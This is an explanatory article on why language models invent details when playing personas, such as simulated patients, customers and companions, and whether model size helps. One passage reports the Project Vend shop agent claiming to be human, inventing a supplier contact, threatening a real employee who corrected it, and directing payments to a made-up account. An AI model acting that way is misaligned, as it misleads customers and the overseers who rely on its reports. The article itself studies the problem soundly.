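# Hallucination in LLM role-play: invented persona facts and the effect of model size

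## What a model works from when it plays a character

In role-play, a large language model speaks as a particular character. Such a model, the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, has learned from a vast body of text to continue whatever text it receives. To set up a character, a developer writes a description, known as a persona or profile, and instructs the model to answer as that person. The description may be one line or several pages long, but it leaves out most of the character's life. When somebody asks about a part it leaves out, a model that stays in character usually has to make something up.

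A language model is commonly said to hallucinate when it states something false or something with no basis in its source material. The details a model invents in role-play resemble the second kind of hallucination, but many are harmless and some uses depend on them. Others contradict the character's description or something the character said a few minutes earlier. Larger models cost more to run, so people who build these characters have a practical reason to ask whether the extra size helps.

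### An example persona

A language model might play a 58-year-old woman in an emergency department, answering typed questions from a medical student or another AI system playing the doctor. Her profile lists chest pain since this morning, an allergy to penicillin and no past surgery, but nothing about her family or work.

Profiles in actual use are longer. *PatientSim* (Kyung, Chung and colleagues, 2025) uses profiles of 24 items each, drawn from the records of a Boston hospital. The items include allergies, medications, pain level, occupation and family medical history. The model receives the profile inside a longer text, the prompt, which in *PatientSim* begins with an instruction to imagine being a patient in the emergency department. The prompt then lists the patient's background and present complaint, describes her personality, command of English, memory and degree of confusion, and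 adds rules of conduct. Two of the rules are to give answers consistent with the profile and the earlier conversation, and to set aside any awareness of being an AI.

Prompts for other characters are built in much the same way. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of AI agents that operate computers for different kinds of people, combines a role-play preamble, the profile and a set of rules in a single message. In *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*, Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025) repeated the instruction never to break character several times, and told the model to disclose symptoms gradually.

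Even a 24-item profile doesn't cover every question a doctor might ask, and Kyung and colleagues consider it infeasible to write down accurate facts for all of them. Some earlier simulators had the model reply "I don't know" to uncovered questions, which limits the doctor to topics somebody anticipated. Others had it report normal test results, which can mislead. Kyung and colleagues instead let the model invent an answer that fits the rest of the profile. They also used a language model to fill some gaps before the interviews, writing a plausible occupation or exercise habit into the profile when the hospital record lacked one. These entries count as given during the interview, although no patient reported them.

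### From prompt to reply

Suppose the doctor asks the woman with chest pain whether anyone in her family has had heart trouble, and her profile has no information about this. The model might have her answer that her father had a heart attack at 60.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes how a model produces such an answer. The model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens w₁ … wₙ, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, written P(wₙ₊₁ | w₁ … wₙ). The software draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating these steps until the reply is complete. The text the model receives at each step, called its context, consists of the persona, the instructions, the conversation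 so far and any part of the reply already generated.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Suppose that, after the doctor's question, the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a reply that begins with "Yes" and 0.4 to one that begins with "No". At a temperature of 1, the software draws in those proportions. At 0.7, the value Kyung and colleagues chose for their patients, the split becomes about 64 to 36, so the same woman would have a family history of heart disease in roughly two interviews out of three. At 0, the software always takes the likeliest token.

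The probabilities depend on the context and on parametric knowledge, which is what the model learned in training and stores in its parameters, or weights (the adjustable numbers inside the network). The context supplies the woman's age, her pain and her allergy. The weights reflect how patients talk, which complaints go along with chest pain, and how often somebody in such a scene mentions a father's heart attack. In *From Persona to Personalization*, a survey of role-playing systems, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out that a model can play a character from either source. The weights hold information about Socrates and Hermione Granger because the training text mentions them often. Nobody has written about the woman with chest pain, so the weights can supply only what is typical of people like her.

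The woman's family history need not be settled before the doctor asks about it. Shanahan and colleagues compare the model to a performer in improvised theatre rather than an actor who has studied a part. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays it picks an object and sticks to it. A chatbot told to think of an object gives answers that fit all its previous ones, and if the player regenerates the final reply, it sometimes names a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, if the reply about the woman's father is regenerated, he may be in perfect health.

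Once she has replied, though, her answer becomes part of the context, and everything she says afterwards depends on both that answer and the profile. If she says ten questions later that nobody in her family has ever had a bad heart, she contradicts her earlier answer, even though the profile has no information about this.

### The model behind the character

A model acquires its range of characters in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which it learns to predict how books, articles, code and forum threads continue. It learns characters because predicting the next line of a story about two rival colleagues, for example, requires some representation of what each of them knows and wants (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026, *The Persona Selection Model*). Post-training then adjusts the weights so that one character, the helpful Assistant of commercial chatbots, answers the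 way the developer prefers. In instruction tuning, a part of post-training, the model learns from examples of instructions paired with good responses. This makes it likely to obey a persona prompt, whereas a model fresh from pre-training might continue the prompt as a document.

A model can also invent personal facts when it plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues cite a Claude model that ran a vending-machine business and told a customer it was wearing a blazer and tie. They attribute this to the model drawing on the many human characters in its training text when it writes the Assistant's lines. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) includes a similar case from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Researchers gave the model a role and then asked whether it was a language model. It replied that it was, but said it was also an engineer who specialized in optimizing systems.

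Model size is the number of parameters, usually given in billions, so an 8B model has eight billion parameters. Kyung and colleagues tested openly available models from 7B to 72B. They ran each of the smallest on one graphics processor and needed four for each of the largest. This difference in hardware makes small models attractive to medical schools. Developers of commercial models often keep the size secret, so comparisons by size rely on open models.

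The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can read at once. When a conversation exceeds it, the software has to cut or summarize the older part, or store it elsewhere and retrieve pieces as needed. A model in reasoning mode writes out intermediate thinking before it replies. This thinking becomes part of the context, so the model can review the penicillin allergy or settle on a family history before it writes the woman's reply. Shanahan and colleagues noted early on that a hidden monologue of this kind would let a chatbot commit to an object in twenty questions.

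An LLM judge is a language model that scores another model's output, usually against written criteria. A single interview can contain dozens of sentences to check against the profile, and few research groups can pay clinicians to read them all. *PatientHub* (2026), a software framework for simulated patients, describes judging by rubric as the practical way to measure quality across the field. Judges also make mistakes, so their scores are easier to trust when researchers have compared a sample with human verdicts.

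### Where invented facts matter

Simulated patients let students practise interviews without the cost of hiring actors, and let developers test medical AI without risk to anyone. Kyung and colleagues cite an estimate that about 80% of diagnoses rest on the patient's history alone, so an invented detail that a doctor would weigh, such as a father's heart attack, can change the diagnosis. A student who reasons correctly from it may reach a conclusion that the case's author never intended. The risk is greater when the persona calls for unreliable speech. *VeriSim* (2026) gives the example of a model that has to play a patient with memory loss and produces a false timeline of the illness that contradicts the medical record.

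Users of games and companion apps want characters to have childhoods, opinions and bad days that no developer wrote down. These invented details cause trouble when the character later contradicts them. If a companion mentions a sister in March and says in May that it is an only child, it contradicts a detail the user cared about, and by then the conversation about the sister may be far outside the context window. If the character comes from a famous novel, the user may also know the book and notice a contradiction with it at once.

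Developers can test an AI agent, such as one that changes airline bookings, with a simulated user in place of a customer. The simulated user's persona contains a goal and a few facts, which it is supposed to reveal as a customer would. An invented fact can make the test result wrong. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) warns that a simulated user who hallucinates details can lead the agent to pass a test it should have failed. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also reports the opposite problem, in which the simulated user's errors make the agent fail. When GPT-4.1 played the customer, annotators found at least one customer error in 47% of airline conversations, and in 13% of all airline conversations an error made it impossible for the agent to finish the task. The corresponding figures were 40% and 12% for retail and 16% and 6% for telephone service. These counts include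 disobeyed instructions and misused tools as well as invented facts, so they give only an upper limit on how often invented facts spoiled a conversation.

Recent simulators can do far better. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) reviewed 312 replies from its simulated user and judged four of them incorrect, or 1.3%. That is a rate per reply, whereas Barres and colleagues counted conversations. If a conversation had ten replies and errors were independent, about 12% of conversations would contain at least one error. The choice of simulator still matters a good deal. In *UserProxyBench* (2026), the same agent, running on GPT-5.5, earned average scores from 0.644 to 0.796 depending only on the simulated user.

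A survey researcher using personas writes or generates thousands of them, asks each the same question and treats the totals as an estimate of public opinion. A single invented detail has little effect on that estimate, but a tendency shared by many of them can skew it. Researchers often ask the model to invent these details. One prompt in *How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes* (2026) gives a model four facts (sex, age, education and income) and asks for a biography of 120 to 150 words, including hobbies and a most memorable experience.

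Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, tested the effect of such additions by having models add more and more detail to personas that contained only census data, then asking the personas to vote in US presidential elections. The personas with census data alone came closest to the real results. With each layer of model-written detail, the simulated electorate moved to the left, until, in one run with Llama 3.1 70B, every state voted Democratic in 2024. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) later tested another model and also found too many Democratic votes in all nine states it covered. Each biography might be believable on its own even when the group as a whole is skewed. The same could happen in a hospital simulation if a model gave every one of a thousand women with chest pain a father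 who had had a heart attack.

These uses give different weight to two questions that are easily confused. The first is how often a model invents, meaning that a character's statement contains a detail the persona does not give. The second is how often a statement contradicts the persona or something the character said earlier. A model that had the woman answer "I don't know" to everything outside her profile would do well on both, but she would be tedious to interview. If it gave her a father with a heart attack, a job in a bakery and two daughters, it would be inventing details without contradicting anything. It could also keep to the topics in her profile and still contradict it by having her tell the doctor that she takes penicillin without any trouble.

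## When an invented detail counts as an error

Every persona leaves out most of a person's life, so if every detail outside it counted as an error, almost any natural conversation would contain errors. But some of these details should count, such as a false family history that leads a student to the wrong diagnosis.

### Four kinds of statement

The profile of the woman with chest pain gives her age and states that the pain began this morning, that she is allergic to penicillin and that she has never had surgery. Her answers to a doctor can relate to that profile in four ways.

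| Kind | Example | Relation to the profile |
|---|---|---|
| Entailed | "I still have my appendix." | She has never had surgery, so nobody has removed it. |
| Plausible invention | "My father had a heart attack at 60." | The profile has nothing about her family, and the claim fits the rest. |
| Contradiction | "They took out my gallbladder ten years ago." | The profile rules out past surgery. |
| Out-of-scope knowledge | "My troponin could still be normal this early." | The claim is true, but few patients would know it. |

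Whether a statement is an entailment, a contradiction or a plausible invention depends on its logical relation to the profile and everything the woman has said so far. If all of that is true, an entailment must also be true, a contradiction cannot be true, and a plausible invention could be true or false.

Out-of-scope knowledge depends on whether the woman could know what she says. Damaged heart muscle releases the protein troponin into the blood, and the level can take hours to rise, so her remark is correct and fits her profile. It sounds wrong because patients rarely know such things. The profile gives no occupation, so the model could still explain the remark by making her a cardiac nurse. No occupation could explain it for a patient in 1850, because nobody had discovered troponin yet. *CHARM* (2026), a test of role-play with characters from many cultures, sets the limit at the character's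 knowledge, which may be much narrower than the model's.

A single sentence can mix these kinds. "Dad had his heart attack the year I had my gallbladder out" invents an illness and contradicts what the profile says about surgery, so anyone counting errors has to split replies into single claims first. Contradictions are also unsupported by the profile, so a figure for unsupported statements normally includes them along with harmless inventions.

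### Factuality, faithfulness and confabulation

Research on hallucination mostly uses another division. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, separate factuality hallucinations from faithfulness hallucinations. Factuality hallucinations conflict with real-world facts or make claims that nobody can check against them. For example, a model might credit Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. Faithfulness hallucinations depart from the user's instructions, the supplied text or the rest of the model's own answer. For example, a summary might place the source of the Nile in the mountains when the original passage places it in the Great Lakes region. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) still sorts its test cases by this division.

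Contradictions in role-play are faithfulness hallucinations, but plausible inventions don't fit well under either faithfulness or factuality. The woman with chest pain does not exist, so no fact about her father could confirm or refute what she tells the doctor. If every uncheckable claim were a factuality hallucination, most lines of a novel would be too. Out-of-scope knowledge, by contrast, can be checked. The remark about troponin is factually correct and agrees with the profile, and at most it disobeys the instruction to speak as the patient.

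*FURINA* (2025), a role-playing benchmark, classifies mistakes about established characters, who appear in the model's training data, as factuality hallucinations. It classifies mistakes about synthesized characters, who are newly written for a test, as faithfulness hallucinations. These categories cover a Hermione Granger who attends the wrong school, but not an invented favourite breakfast that neither the books nor the prompt mentions.

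Some classifications make an exception for fiction. *HAD* (Xu, Hu et al., 2025) excludes "artistic or creative fiction" from fabrication and counts unsupported information as an error only in tasks that require strict adherence to a given text. Summarizing an article is such a task, unlike writing a story. Simulating a patient combines both kinds of task, since the model has to follow the patient's profile on her allergy but invent details about her family.

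A more formal definition has the same problem. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) presents a version in which a function f gives the only correct output f(s) for every input s. A model h hallucinates if, however much it is trained, h(s) ≠ f(s) for at least one s. This works for a question about the capital of France, which has one correct answer, but not for the doctor's question about heart trouble in the family, because the profile allows several answers equally well.

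*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that comes closer to what role-play needs. It requires an evaluator to specify a reference world, the part of that world the model can see, and a policy for conflicts between sources. Each claim then counts as true, false or unknown, and only a false claim makes an answer a hallucination. Suppose a passage gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that he is fictional and has no address. The reply is a hallucination if the reference world is the passage, but correct if the reference world is the real one.

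For the woman with chest pain, the reference world would be her profile and the conversation so far, and the policy would rank both above the model's parametric knowledge. Her father's heart attack would then count as unknown, and a denial of her allergy would count as false. The scheme would need an addition to cover out-of-scope knowledge. Liu and colleagues specify what information is available to the model, but the troponin remark is wrong because it uses information that isn't available to the character.

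Another term for an invented detail is confabulation. Neurologists apply it to patients who fill gaps in their memory with false events and believe in them. Renze (2026), in *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir*, adopts it from Peiqi Sui and colleagues for fluent, confident fabrication that fills gaps. The term fairly describes how the woman gets a father with a heart attack. But the patient has forgotten a real event, while there is no real fact missing from the woman's profile, so calling the detail a confabulation doesn't settle whether it is a mistake.

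### What is true in a story beyond its text

Philosophers of fiction met a similar problem in novels. Conan Doyle never mentions Sherlock Holmes's liver, yet readers are right to assume that Holmes has one. David Lewis's *Truth in fiction* (1978) explains such assumptions with possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. It considers the worlds in which somebody tells the story as known fact, and counts a statement as true in the story if it holds in all of those that differ least from our own. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fiction* (2019), it is true in the stories that Holmes has a liver, but not that his liver is of average size.

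We can read a profile in the same way, as a true record of a woman in a world otherwise like ours. Many possible worlds fit the profile, and in all of them she has a liver and had a mother. Logic alone doesn't get us from the profile to either fact, but the profile doesn't leave them open, so a model can have her mention that she had a mother without filling a gap in it. Her father had a heart attack in some of these worlds and not in others, so the profile leaves his health open, just as the stories leave open the size of Holmes's liver.

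This reading also shows why a model sometimes has to invent details. In practically every world that fits her profile, the woman knows whether she has children. She could therefore answer the question even though the profile doesn't settle the answer, and "I don't know" would suggest a memory loss she isn't supposed to have. She could more plausibly say she doesn't know about her father's heart, since many people know little about their parents' health.

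Lewis's analysis has an awkward consequence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with Napoleon's hair. If Napoleon went into the battle of Austerlitz with exactly 100,001 hairs, then on Lewis's analysis this is also true in the Holmes stories, though no reader could know it. Lewis therefore offered a second version that replaces our world with the world as the author's community openly believed it to be. This version also has awkward consequences, such as making God exist in every Victorian novel that takes no position on the question, because Victorian society openly believed in him.

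Kendall Walton's Reality Principle and Mutual Belief Principle resemble the two versions but don't use possible worlds. Under the Reality Principle, a further claim is true in the story if it would have been true had the facts evident in the story been real. Under the Mutual Belief Principle, the claim is true in the story if the society the story came from openly believed that it would have been true given those facts.

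A simulated patient needs something like both principles. Her body should follow the Reality Principle, so if she is allergic to penicillin, the related drug amoxicillin is dangerous for her too, even if the profile's author didn't think of it. What she says should stay closer to what people like her commonly believe. If the model also bases what she says on actual medicine, she will have out-of-scope knowledge.

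Walton considered his principles rules of thumb, and genre conventions show why. In a typical zombie story, the zombies stumble rather than run, which neither principle readily explains. Medical teaching has conventions too. The prompt for *ClinTutor-R1* (2025), a tutoring system for groups of medical students, states that the case facts entirely define what the patient knows about her condition. Under that convention, a model playing the patient shouldn't fill a gap in the case facts by adding a symptom.

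Unlike a reader, a model that plays a character also writes the next line. Conan Doyle gave Holmes a brother, Mycroft, six years after the first novel. Earlier readers could not have inferred that Mycroft existed, but he fitted what was already in print, and nobody counts him as a mistake. *Postscripts to "Truth in Fiction"* (Lewis, 1983) describes fiction as a cooperative game in which storytellers pretend to pass on history and the audience pretends to learn it. A role-playing model takes both parts, learning about the woman from her profile and then telling the doctor more about her.

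### How an invention binds later answers

Once a model invents a detail about its persona, its later answers must be consistent with that detail, just as later Sherlock Holmes stories had to be consistent with Mycroft's existence once he had appeared in print. If a model playing a woman says in turn 3 that her father had a heart attack, then denies in turn 20 that her family has any history of heart trouble, the error is in turn 20, because the answer in turn 3 contradicted nothing established at the time.

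When two statements conflict, the earlier one may be the error. If a character's profile lists a penicillin allergy, but she says in turn 3 that she takes penicillin without trouble and in turn 20 that she is allergic to it, the error is in turn 3. A character may also correct herself, as people do ("no, sorry, that was my uncle"). A checker that only compares turns would mark this as a contradiction, even though she has openly withdrawn her first answer.

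After a contradiction, it is less clear what the doctor should believe. Conan Doyle put Dr Watson's war wound in the shoulder in one story and in the leg in another. Lewis first proposed accepting only what is true in every consistent version of the stories, so Watson has a wound but not in any particular place. By 1983 he preferred to accept whatever is true in at least one consistent part of the stories. It is then true that Watson has a shoulder wound and true that he has a leg wound, but not that he has both, since he was wounded only once. A student making a diagnosis would do better with the first method, which discards conflicting answers. Someone scoring the model needs to keep both answers on record, as in the second method, to be able to see the conflict.

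### Characters who lie or misremember

Some personas call for false statements. If the profile describes a heavy drinker who hides it from doctors, she should tell a doctor she drinks "hardly a drop", even though this is false in the story. Lewis discusses a song in which the singer plays Ugly Dave, a stockman whose boasts grow until he claims to be "duke of every blasted thing". Within the song's story, Dave is telling a pack of lies. To check a character like the drinker, an evaluator needs two lists, one of what is true of her and one of what she would tell a doctor.

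Simulated patients more often make innocent mistakes, because their personas are forgetful or confused. *Think Like a Doctor* (2026) adapted *PatientSim* so that patients describe their symptoms vaguely, and the talkative ones cover missing details with long, mostly irrelevant answers. Clinicians found these patients more realistic than the originals. Poor recall can explain why a patient gets a date wrong or forgets a pill, but it hardly explains why one would report an operation that never took place.

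A transcript alone may not show whether a false statement is part of the performance. Lewis admitted that he could not analyse the difference between pretending to be a Dave who only pretends to tell the truth and pretending to be a Dave who really tells it. Similarly, a model may give the same wrong date whether it is playing a forgetful patient or failing to follow the profile. Developers can remove much of this doubt by listing in the persona which facts the character gets wrong.

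### Real people and real customers

When a model writes as a real person, the details it invents to fill gaps in its prompt can be true or false. Renze measured how often such details matched her own life. In 2025 she had used several OpenAI models to draft a gift book of 366 first-person entries, one for each day of a leap year, each with a scene from her life. The documented inputs were a template, two sample entries with some personal facts, and a quotation for each day. They did not include her memoirs or other records.

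In July 2026, agents based on Anthropic's Claude compared the central scene of every entry with two memoirs, a collection of her published writing and talks, and other sources independent of the drafts. They could verify 12 scenes (3.3%). Another 227 (62.0%) were invented but used a real setting or real people, 108 (29.5%) had no connection to the record, and 19 (5.2%) contradicted it. Most of the verified scenes came from her public career, such as joining the software company Evernote as its eighth employee. The scenes that contradicted the record included a trip to Disney with children she doesn't have.

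If the same book had described a fictional author, most of its scenes would have been acceptable as plausible inventions. Even the 19 contradictions may not have conflicted with anything in the prompts, because the auditors found them by checking records that the drafting models had not received.

The audit covers one person's life, and models assigned the verdicts, with Renze herself ruling on only four points. An "unverified" entry may still be true, since a scene may have happened without leaving a record, so only the 19 contradicted entries are demonstrably wrong.

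Two raters from a different model family each reviewed a sample of 60 entries. They agreed with the original verdict on whether a scene was verified in 95.0% and 98.3% of cases. On the choice among all four classes, agreement fell to 63.3% and 81.7%, with Cohen's κ of 0.387 (fair) and 0.573 (moderate), where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Most disagreements were about whether a scene was invented in a real setting or had no anchor. In one entry, the persona worked 80-hour weeks at Evernote. She did work there, but no record gives the hours, and the raters disagreed with the original auditor about whether the employer alone made the setting real.

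In August 2026 Renze repeated the drafting for 60 of the days with newer models. Given the documented inputs of 2025, neither GPT-5.4 nor Claude Sonnet 5 produced any scenes that raters could verify, which is unsurprising because neither had her records. Renze then also gave GPT-5.4 excerpts from her writings and instructed it to use only corroborated material and to say when it didn't know. Raters verified 10 of the 60 resulting scenes.

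The other 50 entries are hard to interpret. The excerpts were at most six three-line passages that shared words with the day's quotation, and many may not have contained a usable story. The raters also had to mark an entry "unverified" if it asserted nothing checkable, so in some of the 50 the model may have followed its instructions and left the scene out.

An invented character can cause similar trouble when it deals with real people. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It told customers about its blazer and tie, and claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the Simpsons' address, to sign a contract in person. Much of its prompt, including a name, an email address and a home office, would have suited a human shopkeeper. But one line began "You are a digital agent", so the clothes and the visit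 contradicted its persona.

The same model reported a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, the firm that filled the shelves, but no such person worked there. Nothing in the part of the prompt that Anthropic published rules her out, and she would have been a plausible invention in a game. When a real employee pointed out the error, the model threatened to look for another restocking service. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Anthropic does not know exactly what triggered the model's claims to be human.

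### When a model may invent

Developers of simulated patients follow different rules for a detail like the father's heart attack. Kyung and colleagues allow it in *PatientSim* because it fits the profile. The prompt in *ClinTutor-R1* largely rules it out. *MoBayes* (2026), a system for diagnostic interviews, tells its simulated patients to express uncertainty about any feature the profile doesn't list, so the same answer would be an error there, though its patients occasionally gave such answers anyway. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) applies a strict rule earlier, when a model turns clinical records into structured data for the test: the model must leave missing fields empty and may not infer normal findings.

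These rules can all be right for their own purposes. A contradiction is an error in any use, unless the persona calls for a character who lies or forgets. Out-of-scope knowledge is an error wherever the character's ignorance matters. When the persona leaves a detail open, the model may invent it if there is no real fact to get wrong and nobody will rely on the detail outside the conversation. In that case, it has to invent the detail when the character would obviously know it. Otherwise, the model needs a source or the developer's permission, and it should abstain if it has neither.

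| Use | Invention required | Invention permitted | Invention wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice interviews with a patient | Everyday facts she would know, such as whether she has children | Background that has no bearing on the diagnosis | New symptoms or risk factors, unless the case's author allows them |
| Games and companion apps | A past, tastes and opinions | Almost anything that suits the character and setting | Details that conflict with the source book or earlier conversations |
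| Simulated customers | Ordinary replies that keep the conversation going | Small talk | Booking numbers, dates or wishes that affect the agent's task |
| Opinion surveys | Biographical details that the researcher requests | Details that vary across personas as they do in the population | Details that push many personas towards the same opinion |
| Writing as a real person | None | Scenes that the text openly presents as fiction | Events that readers will take as having happened |
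| Agents that serve real customers | None | A manner of speaking | Claims about staff, payments or physical actions |

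## How playing a character differs from answering a question

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. Kalai's birthday is in the autumn, so all three were wrong, and the model should have said that it didn't know.

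A doctor might also ask the woman with chest pain for her birthday when her profile gives only her age. The model could again produce three different dates in three attempts, but none of them would be wrong, because she has no birthday until the model gives her one. If the model had her say she didn't know, the doctor might mistake that for a symptom of a stroke.

| | Adam Kalai's birthday | The woman's birthday |
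|---|---|---|
| Before the reply | One date is correct | Any day of the year will do |
| If the model has no information | It should abstain | It should choose a date |
| Effect of "I don't know" | The user looks elsewhere | The patient seems confused |
| Once the model has given a date | The date is still right or wrong | The date is now part of her life |
| If a second attempt gives another date | At least one of the two is wrong | Either could be hers |

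Playing a character is no different from answering a question when the character's profile contains the answer. If the profile lists the character's allergies and a doctor in the scene asks about them, the question has a correct answer, and a model that gets it wrong has made an ordinary mistake.

Shanahan and colleagues argue that answering factual questions is itself a kind of role-play. The model plays a helpful and knowledgeable assistant, and it stays in character by saying that the capital of France is Paris. They imagine a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 football World Cup. If it names France, the 2018 winner, as the current champion, it answers as a well-informed person would have in 2018. On this view, answering a question and playing a character differ only in the role the model plays. A good assistant admits that it doesn't know Kalai's birthday, but a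 model playing a patient has to give the patient's birthday to be convincing.

### Twenty questions without an object

A chatbot playing twenty questions doesn't settle on an object at the start. Suppose its answers so far are that the object isn't alive, fits in a pocket and contains metal. The object could still be a key, a coin or a watch. If the player gives up and asks what it was, the chatbot might name a key, then name a coin when the player regenerates the reply.

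Suppose a model playing twenty questions reveals a key in one version of the conversation and a coin in another. Both objects fit the earlier answers, so neither version contains an error. Shanahan and colleagues call the remaining candidates a superposition, meaning a probability distribution over everything consistent with the conversation so far. Each answer rules out some candidates. They apply the same idea to characters: the model starts with a range of people who fit the prompt and narrows it as the dialogue goes on. They take no position on whether the network represents these candidates internally.

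*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the example into a web game for students and compares it to the physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version" of twenty questions, where the object emerges from the questions. An interviewer can shape a character in the same way. A patient character may turn out differently depending on whether the doctor asks if heart disease runs in her family or if her parents are well.

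Because the model never chose an object, there may be no object that fits all its answers. Similarly, the woman with chest pain could mention a 36-year-old son and later say that she became a mother at 30. Each statement is believable for a woman of 58, but they can't both be true, because she would have been 22 when that son was born.

### How typical associations fill a gap

The model is more likely to choose some of the remaining candidates than others. Suppose a developer adds to the woman's profile that she gets up at four every morning. The profile still doesn't give her occupation, and for simplicity this example has only three possibilities. The numbers are illustrative.

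| Occupation | Probability before the new fact | Share who get up at four | Product | Probability after the new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Baker | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| Bus driver | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule, which divides each product by the sum of all three, here 0.21:

P(job | early riser) = P(job) × P(early riser | job) ÷ Σ P(job) × P(early riser | job)

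A language model doesn't carry out this calculation explicitly, but training pushes its probabilities in a similar direction, because texts about people who get up at four mention bakeries more often than schools. The woman would be a baker in four out of seven interviews at a temperature of 1, and in all of them at a temperature of 0.

If she were a real person and a user asked the model for her job, "baker" would be the best guess but would still be wrong three times in seven. For a character, all three jobs are acceptable. The model's choice then affects how it fills the next gap, so a baker is more likely than a teacher to mention flour dust when the doctor asks about her lungs.

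The model fills the gap with whatever usually accompanies the given facts in its training text. At temperature 0, a simulation of a thousand early risers would make them all bakers. Even at temperature 1, the mix of jobs would reflect how people write about early risers, which may differ from the jobs early risers actually have.

### Profiles that models invent for users

Models fill gaps this way even when they aren't asked to play a character. In *The Personalization Mirage*, Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured how much models make up about their users. They wrote or collected 150 user profiles with 15 attributes each, and showed the model only three facts from each profile. One example is a software engineer who went rock climbing at the weekend and whose cat knocked over a coffee.

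The model then had to complete six tasks for the user: write a dating profile and a letter of recommendation, plan a weekend trip, choose a birthday present, describe the user's apartment, and identify the user's main source of stress. An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, split the responses into 143,616 claims about the users and sorted them into four classes. Grounded claims restated a revealed fact, and reasonable claims went one common-sense step beyond it. Stereotyped claims relied on what people in the user's group are supposedly like, and fabricated claims had no basis. Sun and colleagues counted the stereotyped and fabricated claims as over-inference.

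All twelve models over-inferred, in 35.1% of claims for Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B. The rate varied more by task than by model, from 27.0% of claims about birthday presents, where a model could suggest a chalk bag for the climber, to 57.8% of claims about apartments, where the three facts were of little use. Claims about apartments also included the most stereotypes, such as a modern, functional home for the engineer. In the letters of recommendation, most of the over-inference was plain fabrication, which Sun and colleagues attribute to the genre. These letters have to praise someone's achievements, but the models had been given facts about hobbies and pets.

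The models were much more accurate when Sun and colleagues asked them to list everything they could infer about the user. The judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of these inferences incorrect. Listing inferences is easier than writing a letter, so the two results aren't strictly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the invention comes from the demands of the task and not from an inability to tell what the facts support.

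Size made little consistent difference. GPT-5.4 nano, a small model, over-inferred in 37.6% of its claims, and the much more capable GPT-5.5 did so in 38.5%. DeepSeek's v4 Flash and v4 Pro were also close, at 44.6% and 45.4%. However, Google's Gemini 3 Flash was six percentage points worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the only 8B model came last.

One person checked a sample of 400 claims and agreed with the judge 95.0% of the time on whether a claim was over-inference. This supports the overall rates, but small gaps between models are less reliable, particularly because Claude Opus 4.6, one of the better performers, belongs to the same family as the judge.

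These percentages are better evidence of how readily models go beyond a short description. On average, only 25.9% of the claims restated something the user had revealed. The percentages are not error rates for role-play, because a model playing the climbing engineer would have to give the character a home, and a modern apartment would be a plausible invention.

Sun and colleagues also ran a pilot with two users and eight rounds of conversation, in which models kept a written memory of the user. GPT-5.5's memory grew from 18.5 inferred attributes to 125. It recorded an "urban professional lifestyle" in the second round and kept the entry even after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time. The prompt had told the models to preserve earlier attributes, which exaggerates the growth. Still, a character built up this way could acquire contradictions because the model never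 revises its early guesses.

### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues trace guesses about facts to both stages of training. In pre-training, a model can learn facts that follow a pattern, but birthdays don't, so it can only memorize them. Einstein's birthday appears many times in the training text, but the model is unlikely to retain one that appears just once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the model's error rate on such facts right after pre-training will be at least close to the fraction that appear only once. If 20% of birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions.

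Their more general result compares writing a correct statement with recognizing one:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the rate at which the model generates errors, and err_iiv is the rate at which its probabilities would misclassify statements if used to sort valid ones from errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous replies. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, or how far the model's probabilities are from actual frequencies, and is usually small after pre-training. For Kalai's birthday there are two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong dates, so |V|/|E| is only about 0.005. If a model has no information about which date is right, its err_iiv is close to one half and, by the formula, it will nearly always be wrong.

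The argument doesn't extend to details a persona leaves unspecified. All 365 dates are valid birthdays for the woman with chest pain, so no date counts as an error and the bound doesn't apply. A model that spreads its probability over many dates will make mistakes about real people's birthdays, but that spread is necessary when simulating a thousand patients, whose birthdays should vary.

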